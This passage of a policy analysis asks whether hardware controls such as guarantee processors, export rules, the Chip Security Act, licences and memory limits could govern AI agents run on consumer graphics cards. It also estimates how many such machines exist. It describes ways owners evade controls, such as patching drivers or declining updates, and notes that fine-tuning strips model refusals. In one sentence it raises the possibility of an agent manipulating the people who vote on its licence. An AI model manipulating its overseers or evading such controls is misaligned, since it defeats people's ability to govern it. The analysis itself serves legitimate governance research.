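The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It adds a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the rest of the system and inspects all instructions and data that pass through. Both chips sit in a sealed enclosure. If someone opens it, the guarantee processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

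Because the guarantee processor inspects all the chip's traffic, it could enforce more detailed rules than a counter could. It could record the data and methods used in a training run, or prove that certain operations did not happen. Large training runs could require a licence from a majority of a group of governments. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the design, are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how detailed the rules can be. Nobody has published how much inspecting all the traffic would slow the chip down.

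FlexHEG might also restrict how people run models, for instance by allowing only approved software. Recognising an agent would be harder, because the graphics chip does the same work for an agent as for a chatbot, and the harness usually runs on the main processor. A guarantee processor on the graphics chip would detect an agent's longer texts and more frequent calls, but a person summarising long documents could produce the same pattern. Ansari finds no comprehensive framework for governing inference through hardware, because most of these mechanisms were meant for training.

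### How ready the mechanisms are

In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no new basic research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

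| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Attestation | Near-term using existing commercial features; requires R&D to resist a determined state |
| Location by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Expiring licences and off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Counters of operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Limits on linking chips | Near-term for limits outside the chip; speculative within it |
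| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | Requires R&D |

None of these is fully deployable. Other methods are, such as cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and physical inspections, but they suit large sites. Training BLOOM, a large model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh of electricity a day. An RTX 5090 drawing its full 575 watts uses about 14 kWh a day, whether it is running an agent or a game.

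Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop counters and similar on-chip functions, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. The total is five and a half to eight years, so if the companies had started in December 2026, enough chips would be in use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Epoch AI, by comparison, expects most leading AI capabilities to become widely available in less than a year.

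Location checks could arrive much sooner, because recent Nvidia chips already have the keys needed for them. Transformer reports an estimate that the checks could arrive in as little as six months.

The ratings also depend on who attacks the chip. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid costs to look for software flaws, which existing protections can largely handle. A well-funded criminal group could also disturb the chip's voltage while it checks a licence, or measure its power use to work out the secret key. A state with a specialist laboratory could rewire individual circuits, but is unlikely to manage this on thousands of chips. Ansari therefore argues that controls only need to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and criminals, and to leave evidence when a state tampers with a chip. That evidence is useful only if an inspector later examines the chip.

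### Export controls and the gaming cards they caught

The controls with the widest effect so far don't change the chip at all. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In October 2023, BIS tightened the rules with a measure called total processing performance:

*total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation*

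The rules covered chips that scored 4,800 or more, including one gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. It can do about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 5,280 (660 × 8). Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D for China, which scored about 4,710. In the next generation, it cut the RTX 5090's score from about 6,700 to 4,750 and sold that version in China as the RTX 5090 D.

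These changes made little difference to anyone running a model at home, because both Chinese cards kept the full memory and bandwidth of the originals. With a 27B model at 4.5 bits, the RTX 4090 and the 4090 D have the same ceiling of 66 tokens per second. A later version, the RTX 5090 D V2, has a quarter less memory and bandwidth, but its 24 GB still holds the same model. A rule based on arithmetic speed can slow training without doing much to stop people running agents.

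The US has since loosened some export controls and moved to tighten others. In January 2026, the government made it possible again to license sales to China of the H200, a more powerful data-centre chip than the H100, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The same month, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop Chinese companies renting controlled chips in other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that the bill stalled in the Senate, but that BIS took its own steps against such rentals in November. None of these measures restricts what Americans can buy or run at home.

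### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify that advanced AI chips sent abroad have not ended up in countries such as China. Supporters introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee later approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

The definition of a covered chip has narrowed over time. The May 2025 version of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) defined covered chips by their export-control categories. A July 2025 House draft allowed the Commerce Secretary to narrow the definition to chips marketed for AI data centres. By June 2026, the definition itself excluded products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center" (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The amendment also requires the Secretary to keep updating the definition so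 that only data-centre products are subject to the rules. The RTX 4090 would therefore fall outside the Act, even though the export controls covered it.

Whether the controls cover a product depends on its purpose, so coverage doesn't exactly match computing power. The controls might apply to exports of a desk-side workstation built around a data-centre chip, such as HP's ZGX Fury, but they would not apply to a room full of gaming cards.

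Huizenga's text doesn't direct the Secretary to require off-switches, or location checks that need physical changes to a chip, and it doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. Location checks by signal delay are only one of the permitted methods. A company could instead rely on regular on-site audits, or on a trusted American company certifying that it still controls the chips.

The Chip Security Act's deadlines are long. The original bill required basic mechanisms within 180 days, but the committee's March 2026 version allows a year (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Stronger mechanisms might take about four years. If the Act became law in December 2026 on that schedule, the basic mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027 and the stronger ones might not arrive until late 2030. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which gives smugglers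 time to move chips back before an inspection.

In July 2026, members of Congress moved to add the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). He was the last lawmaker who had to approve the bills before negotiators could include them (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to vote on the final defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the chip bills had changed very little in the negotiations, so the data-centre exclusion probably survived.

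Politicians sometimes describe the Act as broader than it is. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to. Under Huizenga's version, a gaming card would not need one.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can do part of what the Act would require. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, lets data-centre operators monitor the condition of their chips. It can also estimate where the chips are, using attestation and the travel time of signals between the operator's machines and Nvidia's servers. TechRound reports that Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips, which have better security features for attestation than older generations.

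On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not give a start date or say which chips the requirement covers.

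Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, a number that nobody outside the company appears to have checked. That is small for a worldwide system. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what one leading developer might use to train its systems. The software also depends on a business relationship between Nvidia and the operator, which gives Nvidia a way to enforce its use. Someone who buys a gaming card in a shop has no such relationship, and Nvidia has not announced any plan to extend the requirement to those cards.

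### Where proposals for strict limits draw the line

Some researchers want much tighter limits, including an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Even they leave small numbers of chips alone.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for such a halt, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It would require countries to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, and would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak would take nearly seven years to perform that many operations, so a group just below the chip limit could not easily break the training ban by itself. Sixteen H100s also cost about half a million dollars in 2025, more than nearly all private individuals could afford, so monitors could concentrate on organisations.

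Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, suggest a lower limit in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They offer the number as a guess. Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system would need, so they would rather set a limit that is probably too low than risk one that is too high.

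Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute sets his limits far higher in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one, which is the output of about 100,000 H100s. Aguirre wants to keep AI tools available but prevent systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He expects that dangerous combination to need a very large amount of computing.

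O'Gara and colleagues give practical reasons for a similar focus. A few companies build the most advanced systems, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so regulators can watch them far more easily than every start-up and university. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so controls on them would affect few other users. O'Gara and colleagues also argue that the most advanced systems pose the greatest danger, because models at the time gave malicious actors only limited help.

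The practical argument has held up better than the argument about danger. In early 2025, O'Gara and colleagues named OpenAI's o1 as an example of the most advanced AI. By that July, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model small enough to run on one gaming card, had nearly matched it. Such a card has a fraction of an H100's computing power, which puts it far below even the eight-chip limit. Leaving small machines alone is therefore safe only if last year's leading models are safe in anyone's hands. All these limits were designed mainly to stop people building more powerful AI, whereas a rule against autonomous agents would have to govern how people use models they can already download.

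## Could the controls be extended to consumer chips?

Governments could lower the existing limits or require new functions in gaming cards, but no proposed control can distinguish an autonomous agent from a permitted tool. Designs that don't rely on this distinction would restrict everything a card does, including games, video work and ordinary chatbots. Most of these designs would still leave enough capacity to run one agent. The only large attempt to limit a single use of gaming cards, Nvidia's cap on cryptocurrency mining, lasted about 15 months.

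### From 16 H100s to one gaming card

MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains the most precise limit that a government could lower. It would require monitoring for any linked or co-located group of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. The table converts that limit into RTX 5090s.

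| Measure | 16 H100s | One RTX 5090 | Cards allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 15,824 trillion | 210 trillion | 75 |
| Total processing performance | 253,184 | about 6,700 | 37 |
| Memory | 1,280 GB | 32 GB | 40 |

The first two rows differ because the processing score counts the card's faster, less precise arithmetic mode. Even the strictest row allows 37 cards, which would cost about $244,000 at November's lowest price. A single card running an agent reaches 1.3 per cent of the limit by 16-bit speed and 2.5 per cent by memory. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit high enough that ordinary people would not break it.

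Some home set-ups come closer to the memory limit. Ten computers with 128 GB of unified memory reach 1,280 GB, and ten of the AMD mini PCs would cost about $36,500. The eleven machines needed to hold Kimi K3 would exceed the limit if unified memory counts as "accelerator memory". *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends counting only high-bandwidth memory, the stacked type used in data-centre chips. Gaming cards and mini PCs use other types of memory, so under that definition the controls would cover them only on the basis of their computing power.

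The limit would have to fall about 38-fold to cover one RTX 5090, measured by total processing performance, the strictest of the three measures. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. If regulators lowered the limit at the same rate, it would reach a single card in a little over three years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider such monitoring morally undesirable. They propose restricting AI research instead, partly so that the limit can stay where it is. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower its computation limit as algorithms improve, which could eventually bring the limit down to personal machines.

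### Could a lower limit stop only harmful uses?

Puri tested this idea by simulating four harmful campaigns that use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Each one imitates a real case.

| Campaign | Real case | Simulated output | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing e-mails | A 2015 fraud that cost the network company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 e-mails | 15 to 30 days |
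| Political posts | 13,000 automated accounts posting about the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Fake nude images | DeepNude, an app that people downloaded over 95,000 times in a week | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |
| Cloned voice in a phone call | Voice scams reported in a 2023 survey | one spoken reply | 1 to 2 seconds |

Puri ran image, speech and text models on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each task needed. The simulation then varied the size of the model, the length of the messages and other settings. Puri took the range that covered 95 per cent of the results and widened it tenfold at each end, to allow for extra research by the attacker or more efficient software. Most of each range fell within the capacity of one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. The combined capacity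 of ten V100s, which Puri says cost only thousands of dollars on eBay, exceeded the top of every range.

Puri then estimated how much computation five legitimate jobs need and concluded that each needs more than any of the harmful campaigns. If so, a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop all five jobs.

The published figures don't fully support this. The smallest simulated botnet writes 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each with a 2B model. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 2 billion × 2.5 million = 10^16 operations, or 10,000 trillion. The table compares totals calculated this way for the two text campaigns with Puri's estimates for the legitimate jobs.

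| Job | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a day of e-mail for 1,000 employees | 100 to 1,000 |
| **Phishing campaign** | 1,000 to 750,000 |
| **Political botnet** | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
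| Training a system that recommends adverts | 1 million to 10 million |

Only the last job clearly needs more computation than either campaign. The two smallest need less than the botnet, although both estimates are probably too low. Puri gives the e-mail job as 800,000 tokens, but Puri's own figures of 1,000 employees, 100 e-mails each and 100 tokens per e-mail give 10 million. The corrected job needs about 10,000 trillion operations, as many as the smallest botnet. The call-centre estimate works out to fewer than 0.2 billion operations for each second of speech, about what a language model with 90 million parameters uses to process one token.

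A limit could therefore stop the larger text campaigns and spare some legitimate work, but it would have to be very low. Even the largest botnet's work, spread over 15 days, averages 0.46 trillion operations per second, which is 0.2 per cent of an RTX 5090's peak and about 2 per cent of what the RTX 3070 Laptop can do. A limit at that level would disable nearly every graphics chip on sale, so Puri's practical conclusion holds even though the comparison behind it is weaker than it looks.

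Puri's campaigns mostly generate messages and don't involve long agent sessions. Suppose an agent researched 1,000 recipients, reading 100,000 tokens and writing 4,600 per recipient. With a 27B model, this would take about seven times as much compute as the largest phishing campaign, which is still within Puri's tenfold margin. One RTX 5090 could finish in about two and a half days at the speeds estimated earlier.

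The simulation measures what a campaign costs to run and assumes that the model is good enough to succeed. Puri cites a study in which models as small as 7B parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones, but acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models under 30B could carry out these campaigns. The phishing case also assumes that the attacker already controls company e-mail accounts. Breaking into those accounts may be the hardest part of the fraud, and limiting the attacker's graphics card would do little to prevent the break-in.

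### What a chip can detect

Since a limit on quantity is too blunt, a regulator might want the chip to recognise agents and block only those. This would be difficult because the chip does the same arithmetic whatever the tokens mean. Suppose the model writes a command that deletes a folder. A chatbot only shows the user the command, whereas an agent's harness runs it. The graphics chip produces the same tokens in both cases, and the harness acts on them from the main processor or from another computer on the network. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) makes the broader point that an agent's capability lies as much in the software around the model as in the model itself.

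Software can already recognise some kinds of AI work. Ansari's earlier paper describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy each chip's cores and memory were. But telling training from other computing is much easier than telling an agent from a chatbot. The classifiers also ran in clusters whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work.

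Even a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy would cause serious problems on personal machines. If one session in 100 ran a forbidden agent, and the classifier correctly identified 95 per cent of both forbidden and permitted sessions, then out of 1,000 sessions it would catch 9 or 10 of the 10 forbidden ones and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990. More than four in five flagged sessions would be innocent. If the chip automatically slowed or stopped flagged sessions, it would disrupt far more permitted users than forbidden ones.

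A classifier could get better evidence from inside the model. *Beyond Training* describes logging which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses for each request, which could reveal whether the model is writing code, recalling facts or reasoning. The logs would not show whether anything runs the code, and none of the providers Ansari examined offers them to customers.

Commercial providers have more direct controls. They can require permission before an agent acts, run its tools in an isolated environment and suspend a customer's account. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing how people use models and finds that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial service. The ratings cover large commercial providers, and Ansari treats local use as a gap in coverage. At home, the owner installs the harness and decides which permissions it needs.

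### Allowing only approved models

A chip could instead refuse to run any model that lacks a digital signature from an approved authority. It would check that the file matches one on the approved list, much as a game console checks that its maker has approved a game. The chip would not need to analyze what the model is doing.

Requiring signatures could keep a model's built-in safeguards in place. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but changing even one weight changes the file and invalidates the signature. The authority could also decline to sign models it considers too capable. The scheme would not stop agents, because a signed model works in any harness. To prevent all agents, the authority would have to approve only models that are useless as agents, which would exclude most of the good coding and chat models.

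The scheme would break most of the home uses described earlier. Anyone who compressed a model to fit a particular card or trained an adapter on a company's invoices would need a new signature. Researchers could not test a new model without approval. A larger problem is that a graphics chip has no built-in way to recognize a model. It multiplies tables of numbers for language models, image filters, physics simulations and game features that sharpen the picture. To stop a user from presenting an unapproved model as some other program, the authority would have to approve every program that uses the chip, which would make the personal computer a closed system much like a game console.

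An owner also physically has the machine and has time to study it. The chip has to perform the check without help from anyone the regulator trusts, and a flaw in the check could affect every card of that type. The owner might avoid the graphics chip by running a mixture-of-experts model from system memory, so the rule would have to cover main processors too.

### Licensing an amount of use

A licence could limit how much a chip computes without checking what it runs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a simple version that a manufacturer could deliver through a firmware update, and estimates that existing AI chips with certain common security features could support it within a year.

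Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, apply the idea to agents. People affected by an agent would contribute to one side that wants it to run or another that wants it stopped. The strength of each side is

*support = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²*

so many small contributions count for more than one large one. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each produce (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 produces only 36. If the supporters win by a large enough margin, the chip receives a signed licence for a certain amount of computation, up to a ceiling set by safety tests. The agent stops when it has used up the allowance.

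The design suits a small class of agents, such as those run by a town or a scientific consortium. Chandra and colleagues require a definable community of affected people, effects that are reversible and not catastrophic, harm that grows with computation, and outcomes that someone can verify. They say that an agent might manipulate the people who vote on it, and they have not solved this problem. A private agent on a gaming card usually has no definable community around it, and its owner would have no reason to join the scheme unless a law required it.

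A simpler law could give every card the same token allowance. In Zhu and colleagues' data, an average coding request involves roughly 12,000 tokens of new input and output, if the software keeps its cache. One million tokens a day would therefore cover about 80 such requests, or summaries of ten books of 100,000 tokens each. An allowance might prevent someone from running agents around the clock, but any allowance large enough for a heavy user of permitted tools would also be enough to run a useful agent.

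Slowing an unlicensed card instead of stopping it would hurt gamers more than people running agents. If an RTX 5090 ran at 1 per cent of its arithmetic speed but kept its full memory speed, most modern games would be unplayable, but a 27B model could still write up to 39 tokens per second. Reading the 875 new tokens of a typical agent step would take about 23 seconds. An average coding request might take five or six minutes, compared with 4.3 minutes for the hosted agents in Zhu and colleagues' data.

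Licences would also give whoever issued them the power to disable people's computers. US lawmakers have been wary of this even for data-centre chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft chip bill that excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip's functions without due process. Owners could also decline firmware updates, so a licensing scheme would work better if it were built into new chips.

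### Less memory and slower links

Regulators could limit the hardware itself instead of relying on software checks. Export rules already provide a precedent for limiting memory bandwidth. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) reports that the United States reviews some chip exports to China and Macau case by case only if the chip has a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The RTX 5090 is far below both thresholds, with a score of about 6,700 and bandwidth of about 1,792 GB/s.

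A bandwidth limit would have to be very low to matter for an agent. Holding the dense Qwen3.8-27B to five tokens per second, the bottom of Engadget's range for reading pace, would require a limit of about 76 GB/s. An ordinary Apple M4 laptop has 120 GB/s. Even at that limit of 76 GB/s, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could write up to 45 tokens per second, because it reads only a small part of its weights for each token.

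Limiting memory would work somewhat better. Qwen3.8-27B needs 21.7 GB for a 100,000-token session, so a 16 GB limit on graphics cards would keep that session from fitting on one card. But kuroko ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a 16 GB card, and the model passed all 29 of kuroko's short coding tests. Lewis ran an 80B model at about 25 tokens per second with a 12 GB card by storing most of the model in system memory. A rule that also covered system memory would affect computers used for video editing, large databases or scientific work. Some owners can also add memory to their graphics cards themselves, as the user with twelve modified RTX 4090s apparently did.

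The limit would quickly become less effective as models improved. If the number of parameters needed for a given score keeps halving every three and a half months, halving the memory of every new card would delay AI users by about that long. The number needed to store facts falls much more slowly, so the delay could be longer for tasks that depend on factual knowledge. Buyers who wanted more memory for games or 3D design would still have to go without it.

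Limits on links between chips suit gaming cards better. In 2024, RAND researchers developed the idea of a fixed set, an approved group of chips with only slow links to chips outside it. One aim was to let gaming chips avoid export restrictions without letting buyers combine thousands of them to train a large model. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes combining fixed sets with offline licences for exported AI chips. The limits on links would not affect an ordinary gamer with one card, but they might affect a studio that renders films on many linked cards.

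The limit would not affect home agents, which need little or no linking, and it might not stop determined developers from training models. Rahman says a fixed set would block the communication between sites that newer training methods need. But he calculates that these methods could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations with less than 40 megabits per second (0.005 GB/s) of traffic at each site. The version of the limit described earlier allows almost 1 GB/s outside the set. Blocking such training would need a limit at least 200 times as strict, which could interfere with ordinary networked work.

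### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried before to restrict one kind of work on consumer cards. In early 2021, people were buying gaming cards in large numbers to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network paid them for doing calculations. Gamers could not find cards at normal prices. Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, but run games normally. Nvidia also introduced separate cards for miners and soon extended the limit to most other gaming cards of that generation.

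Within weeks of announcing the limit, Nvidia mistakenly released a test version of its software that removed it from the RTX 3060. Later in 2021, mining programs recovered part of the lost speed on other cards. In May 2022, about 15 months after the announcement, the mining company NiceHash released a program that it said restored full speed on most of those cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed most of the reason for the limit.

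Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining had advantages that a limit on agents would lack. Ethereum mining repeats one known calculation that games rarely resemble, so the card could detect a stable pattern. There is no such difference between running an agent and running a chatbot. Halving the speed also hurt miners badly because their profit depended on calculations per unit of electricity. The same penalty would lower an RTX 5090's estimated speed with a 27B model from 80 to 40 tokens per second in a short chat, which is still faster than most people read.

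Miners had a stronger financial motive to defeat the limit on mining than most hobbyists would have to defeat a limit on agents, so a limit on agents might attract less effort at first. That difference would shrink if local agents became valuable to businesses, since a program that defeats the limit only has to be written once.

### Raising the cost for most people

Defenders of hardware controls reply that a control can be useful without being unbreakable. Many people never change the settings on a new device, and even more would never install unofficial firmware or open a $6,600 card. Nvidia's mining limit slowed many miners for months. If the aim is to reduce how many people run agents casually, a default limit could have a real effect even if experts know how to remove it.

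In Rahman's analysis, adding a memory limit to the 16-H100 rule would raise the cost of a secret, illegal 10^25-operation training run by roughly 50 per cent and require about five times as many sites to get an equally good model. Each additional site needs equipment, maintenance and people who might report the operation, so the limit makes the other methods of detection more effective.

A modest increase in cost would not make the owner of a home agent more likely to be caught, because the owner needs only one card, which looks like any other gaming purchase, and no staff who might become whistleblowers. The effect of a control therefore depends on how much effort each owner needs to defeat it. Most owners won't physically alter a chip, but if one skilled person can publish a program that removes the control, everyone else can defeat it with almost no effort, as happened with the mining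 limit. This is a reason to prefer controls built deep into the chip over those in firmware, but the deeper controls need years of development and would miss the chips already sold.

Falling costs reduce the effect in either case. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who seek an AI capability when its value to them exceeds its cost. As the cost falls, more actors have a reason to seek the capability, which widens the gap between the number who want access and the number the rules were designed to tolerate. At recent card prices, the cost of the memory needed for a given benchmark score still falls about fivefold a year. At that rate, a control that tripled the cost of running an agent would lose its effect in about eight months.

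## What about the machines people already own?

Tens of millions of personal computers can probably run a useful agent already, and controls built into new chips would not affect them. If every new machine had controls from a certain date, and machines lasted five years on average, more than a third of those in use five years later would still lack controls. Meanwhile, smaller models would make the old machines more capable. Manufacturers could add some controls to existing chips through software updates, but owners can decline the updates, and privacy law limits what such software could report.

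### Counting the machines

Nobody counts the computers that can run an agent. The best evidence is a monthly survey by Valve, which owns Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. The survey records the hardware of Steam users who agree to take part. The shares in the table come from ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). Each low estimate is the smaller share multiplied by 132 million monthly users, which was Valve's last announced total, from 2021, according to DemandSage. Each high estimate is the larger share multiplied by 198 million, an analyst's estimate for late 2025 reported in tbreak's *Steam Estimated at 200 Million Monthly Users, Over 50% Larger Than PlayStation* (2026).

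| Graphics memory | October 2026 | November 2026 | Steam users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 26.9% | 35.0% | 36 to 69 million |
| 12 GB | 12.9% | 20.8% | 17 to 41 million |
| 16 GB | 26.4% | 17.1% | 23 to 52 million |
| 24 GB | 5.4% | 2.3% | 3 to 11 million |

People can't have changed their cards this much in a month. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, suspects a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory. PC Gamer reports that Valve had already fixed a fault that misreported some cards' memory.

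The 16 GB share was probably too high even before November. TechRadar (2026) puts it at 6.8 per cent in August 2025. To reach October's share, 26 to 39 million more users would have needed such cards within 14 months. Based on quarterly figures, manufacturers ship only about 47 million graphics boards of all kinds a year, or 55 million in 14 months (Peddie, 2025, *Global add-in board market*; GfxSpeak, *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report*; Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). HotHardware suspects that the survey includes many graphics chips that use the computer's ordinary memory.

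A 24 GB card has barely enough memory for Qwen3.8-27B and a 100,000-token agent session, so 3 to 11 million Steam users could run an agent of that class entirely on their card. A 16 GB card was enough for the model that passed all of kuroko's short coding tests. Including 16 GB cards adds at least 23 million users on the survey's figures, but perhaps only 9 million if the August 2025 share is more accurate.

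Steam also misses many machines. More than half of its active users played on more than one device in 2025 (gamedevreports, 2026, *Valve*), and people who use a computer only for work may not have Steam. Macs make up 2.25 per cent of the November survey, though their unified memory suits language models well. Apple stopped publishing unit sales in 2018. Outside analysts usually estimate sales of somewhat over 20 million Macs a year, but that figure doesn't show how many have enough memory.

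The total computing power of these machines is even less certain, since Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its count of AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s. At that rate, Steam users' 24 GB cards would equal 1 to 3.5 million H100s, though many of the cards are older and slower. For a rule about agents, the number of machines matters more than their combined power, because an agent needs only one machine.

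### How long replacement takes

Suppose that every new machine has controls from a given date, the total number of machines stays the same, and owners retire a constant fraction of the old ones each year. Then:

*share without controls = e^(−years since the start ÷ average life in years)*

The table compares this with a simpler assumption, that every machine lasts equally long.

| Life of a machine | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
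|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 years | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 years on average | 55% | 37% | 14% |
| Exactly 8 years | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| 8 years on average | 69% | 54% | 29% |

The averages are more realistic, because some people replace a card after two years and others keep one for ten. Jon Peddie Research, which publishes the shipment figures, has forecast between 152 and 193 million graphics boards in use by the end of the decade. Dividing that by yearly shipments gives an average life of only three or four years. But *November Steam Survey* (Schroth, 2026) reports that the RTX 3060, a card from 2021, tied for the most common card on Steam in October 2026. Five years seems a reasonable average, and the true figure may be higher, since a card that leaves one computer often ends up in another.

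High prices are likely to keep existing hardware in use for longer. UNIAN's *Steam розкрив, на яких відеокартах грають користувачі у 2026 році* (2026) reports that graphics cards became 35 per cent more expensive in three months, and that the memory maker SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply even in 2030. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) concludes that players are updating their software but keeping their hardware. If buyers disliked the controls, old cards would become more valuable, giving owners another reason to keep them.

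Data centres are different because their computing power grows so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. If that continued, chips made before the controls would provide only 8 per cent of the total after three years, even if all of them stayed in use.

These periods start when controlled chips go on sale. If development takes 18 months to 4 years from December 2026, sales would start between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. More than a third of home machines would still lack controls at some point between 2033 and 2035.

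### The old machines become more capable

A machine without controls can run better models every year, because the number of parameters needed for a given score falls roughly tenfold a year on Puri's measure. The table shows how many machines without controls could run an agent like today's Qwen3.8-27B, as a percentage of all machines at the start. To be cautious, it assumes a slower decline, with the memory needed for that agent halving every two years, from 24 GB to 12 GB and then 6 GB, and falling no further. It also assumes that machines last five years on average, and it leaves out cards with less than 8 GB.

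| Years since controls began | Card needed | Old machines still in use | Able to run the agent, November shares | Able to run the agent, October shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 GB | 100% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 12 GB | 67% | 27% | 30% |
| 4 | 8 GB | 45% | 34% | 32% |
| 10 | 8 GB | 14% | 10% | 10% |

The number of uncontrolled machines that can run this agent rises at first, even though owners retire a third of the old machines in the first two years. After ten years the number is still higher than at the start. The increase would be smaller if cards with little memory go out of use first, and slower if the agent's work depends on stored facts, which compress less well than reasoning does. Replacing old machines would contain a given capability only if they went out of use faster than the hardware requirement fell.

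### Adding controls by update

Manufacturers could try to reach old machines by updating the firmware or the driver, the software other programs use to communicate with a graphics chip. Existing chips have some functions that would help. Adapting the H100's counters would be the cheapest way to measure use, but Ansari considers it the weakest design against cheating.

Nvidia's location check for data centres began as an optional update that customers install themselves. TRT World reports that the check uses the chips' confidential-computing functions, which protect data during processing, and that Nvidia was looking for ways to support two older generations of chips. Nvidia markets the confidential-computing functions for data centres, not gaming cards.

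A gaming driver already recognises many games by name and adjusts its settings for them. An update could look for llama.cpp in the same way and refuse to run it, but the owner could rename the program or change its code, which is public. On Linux, Nvidia and AMD also publish much of their driver code, so a programmer could delete the check and share the result. Signed firmware is harder to alter, but recent Nvidia cards load much of their firmware from the driver at each startup, so an owner who keeps the old driver keeps the old firmware too.

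Declining updates causes more problems for a gamer than for someone running an agent. New games often need new drivers, and online games can lock out old software. A downloaded model doesn't need new drivers or an internet connection, so an owner could update the gaming computer and keep an older one offline for agents. An agent that searches the web needs a connection, but the owner can run the model on an offline machine and the harness on a connected computer in the same home.

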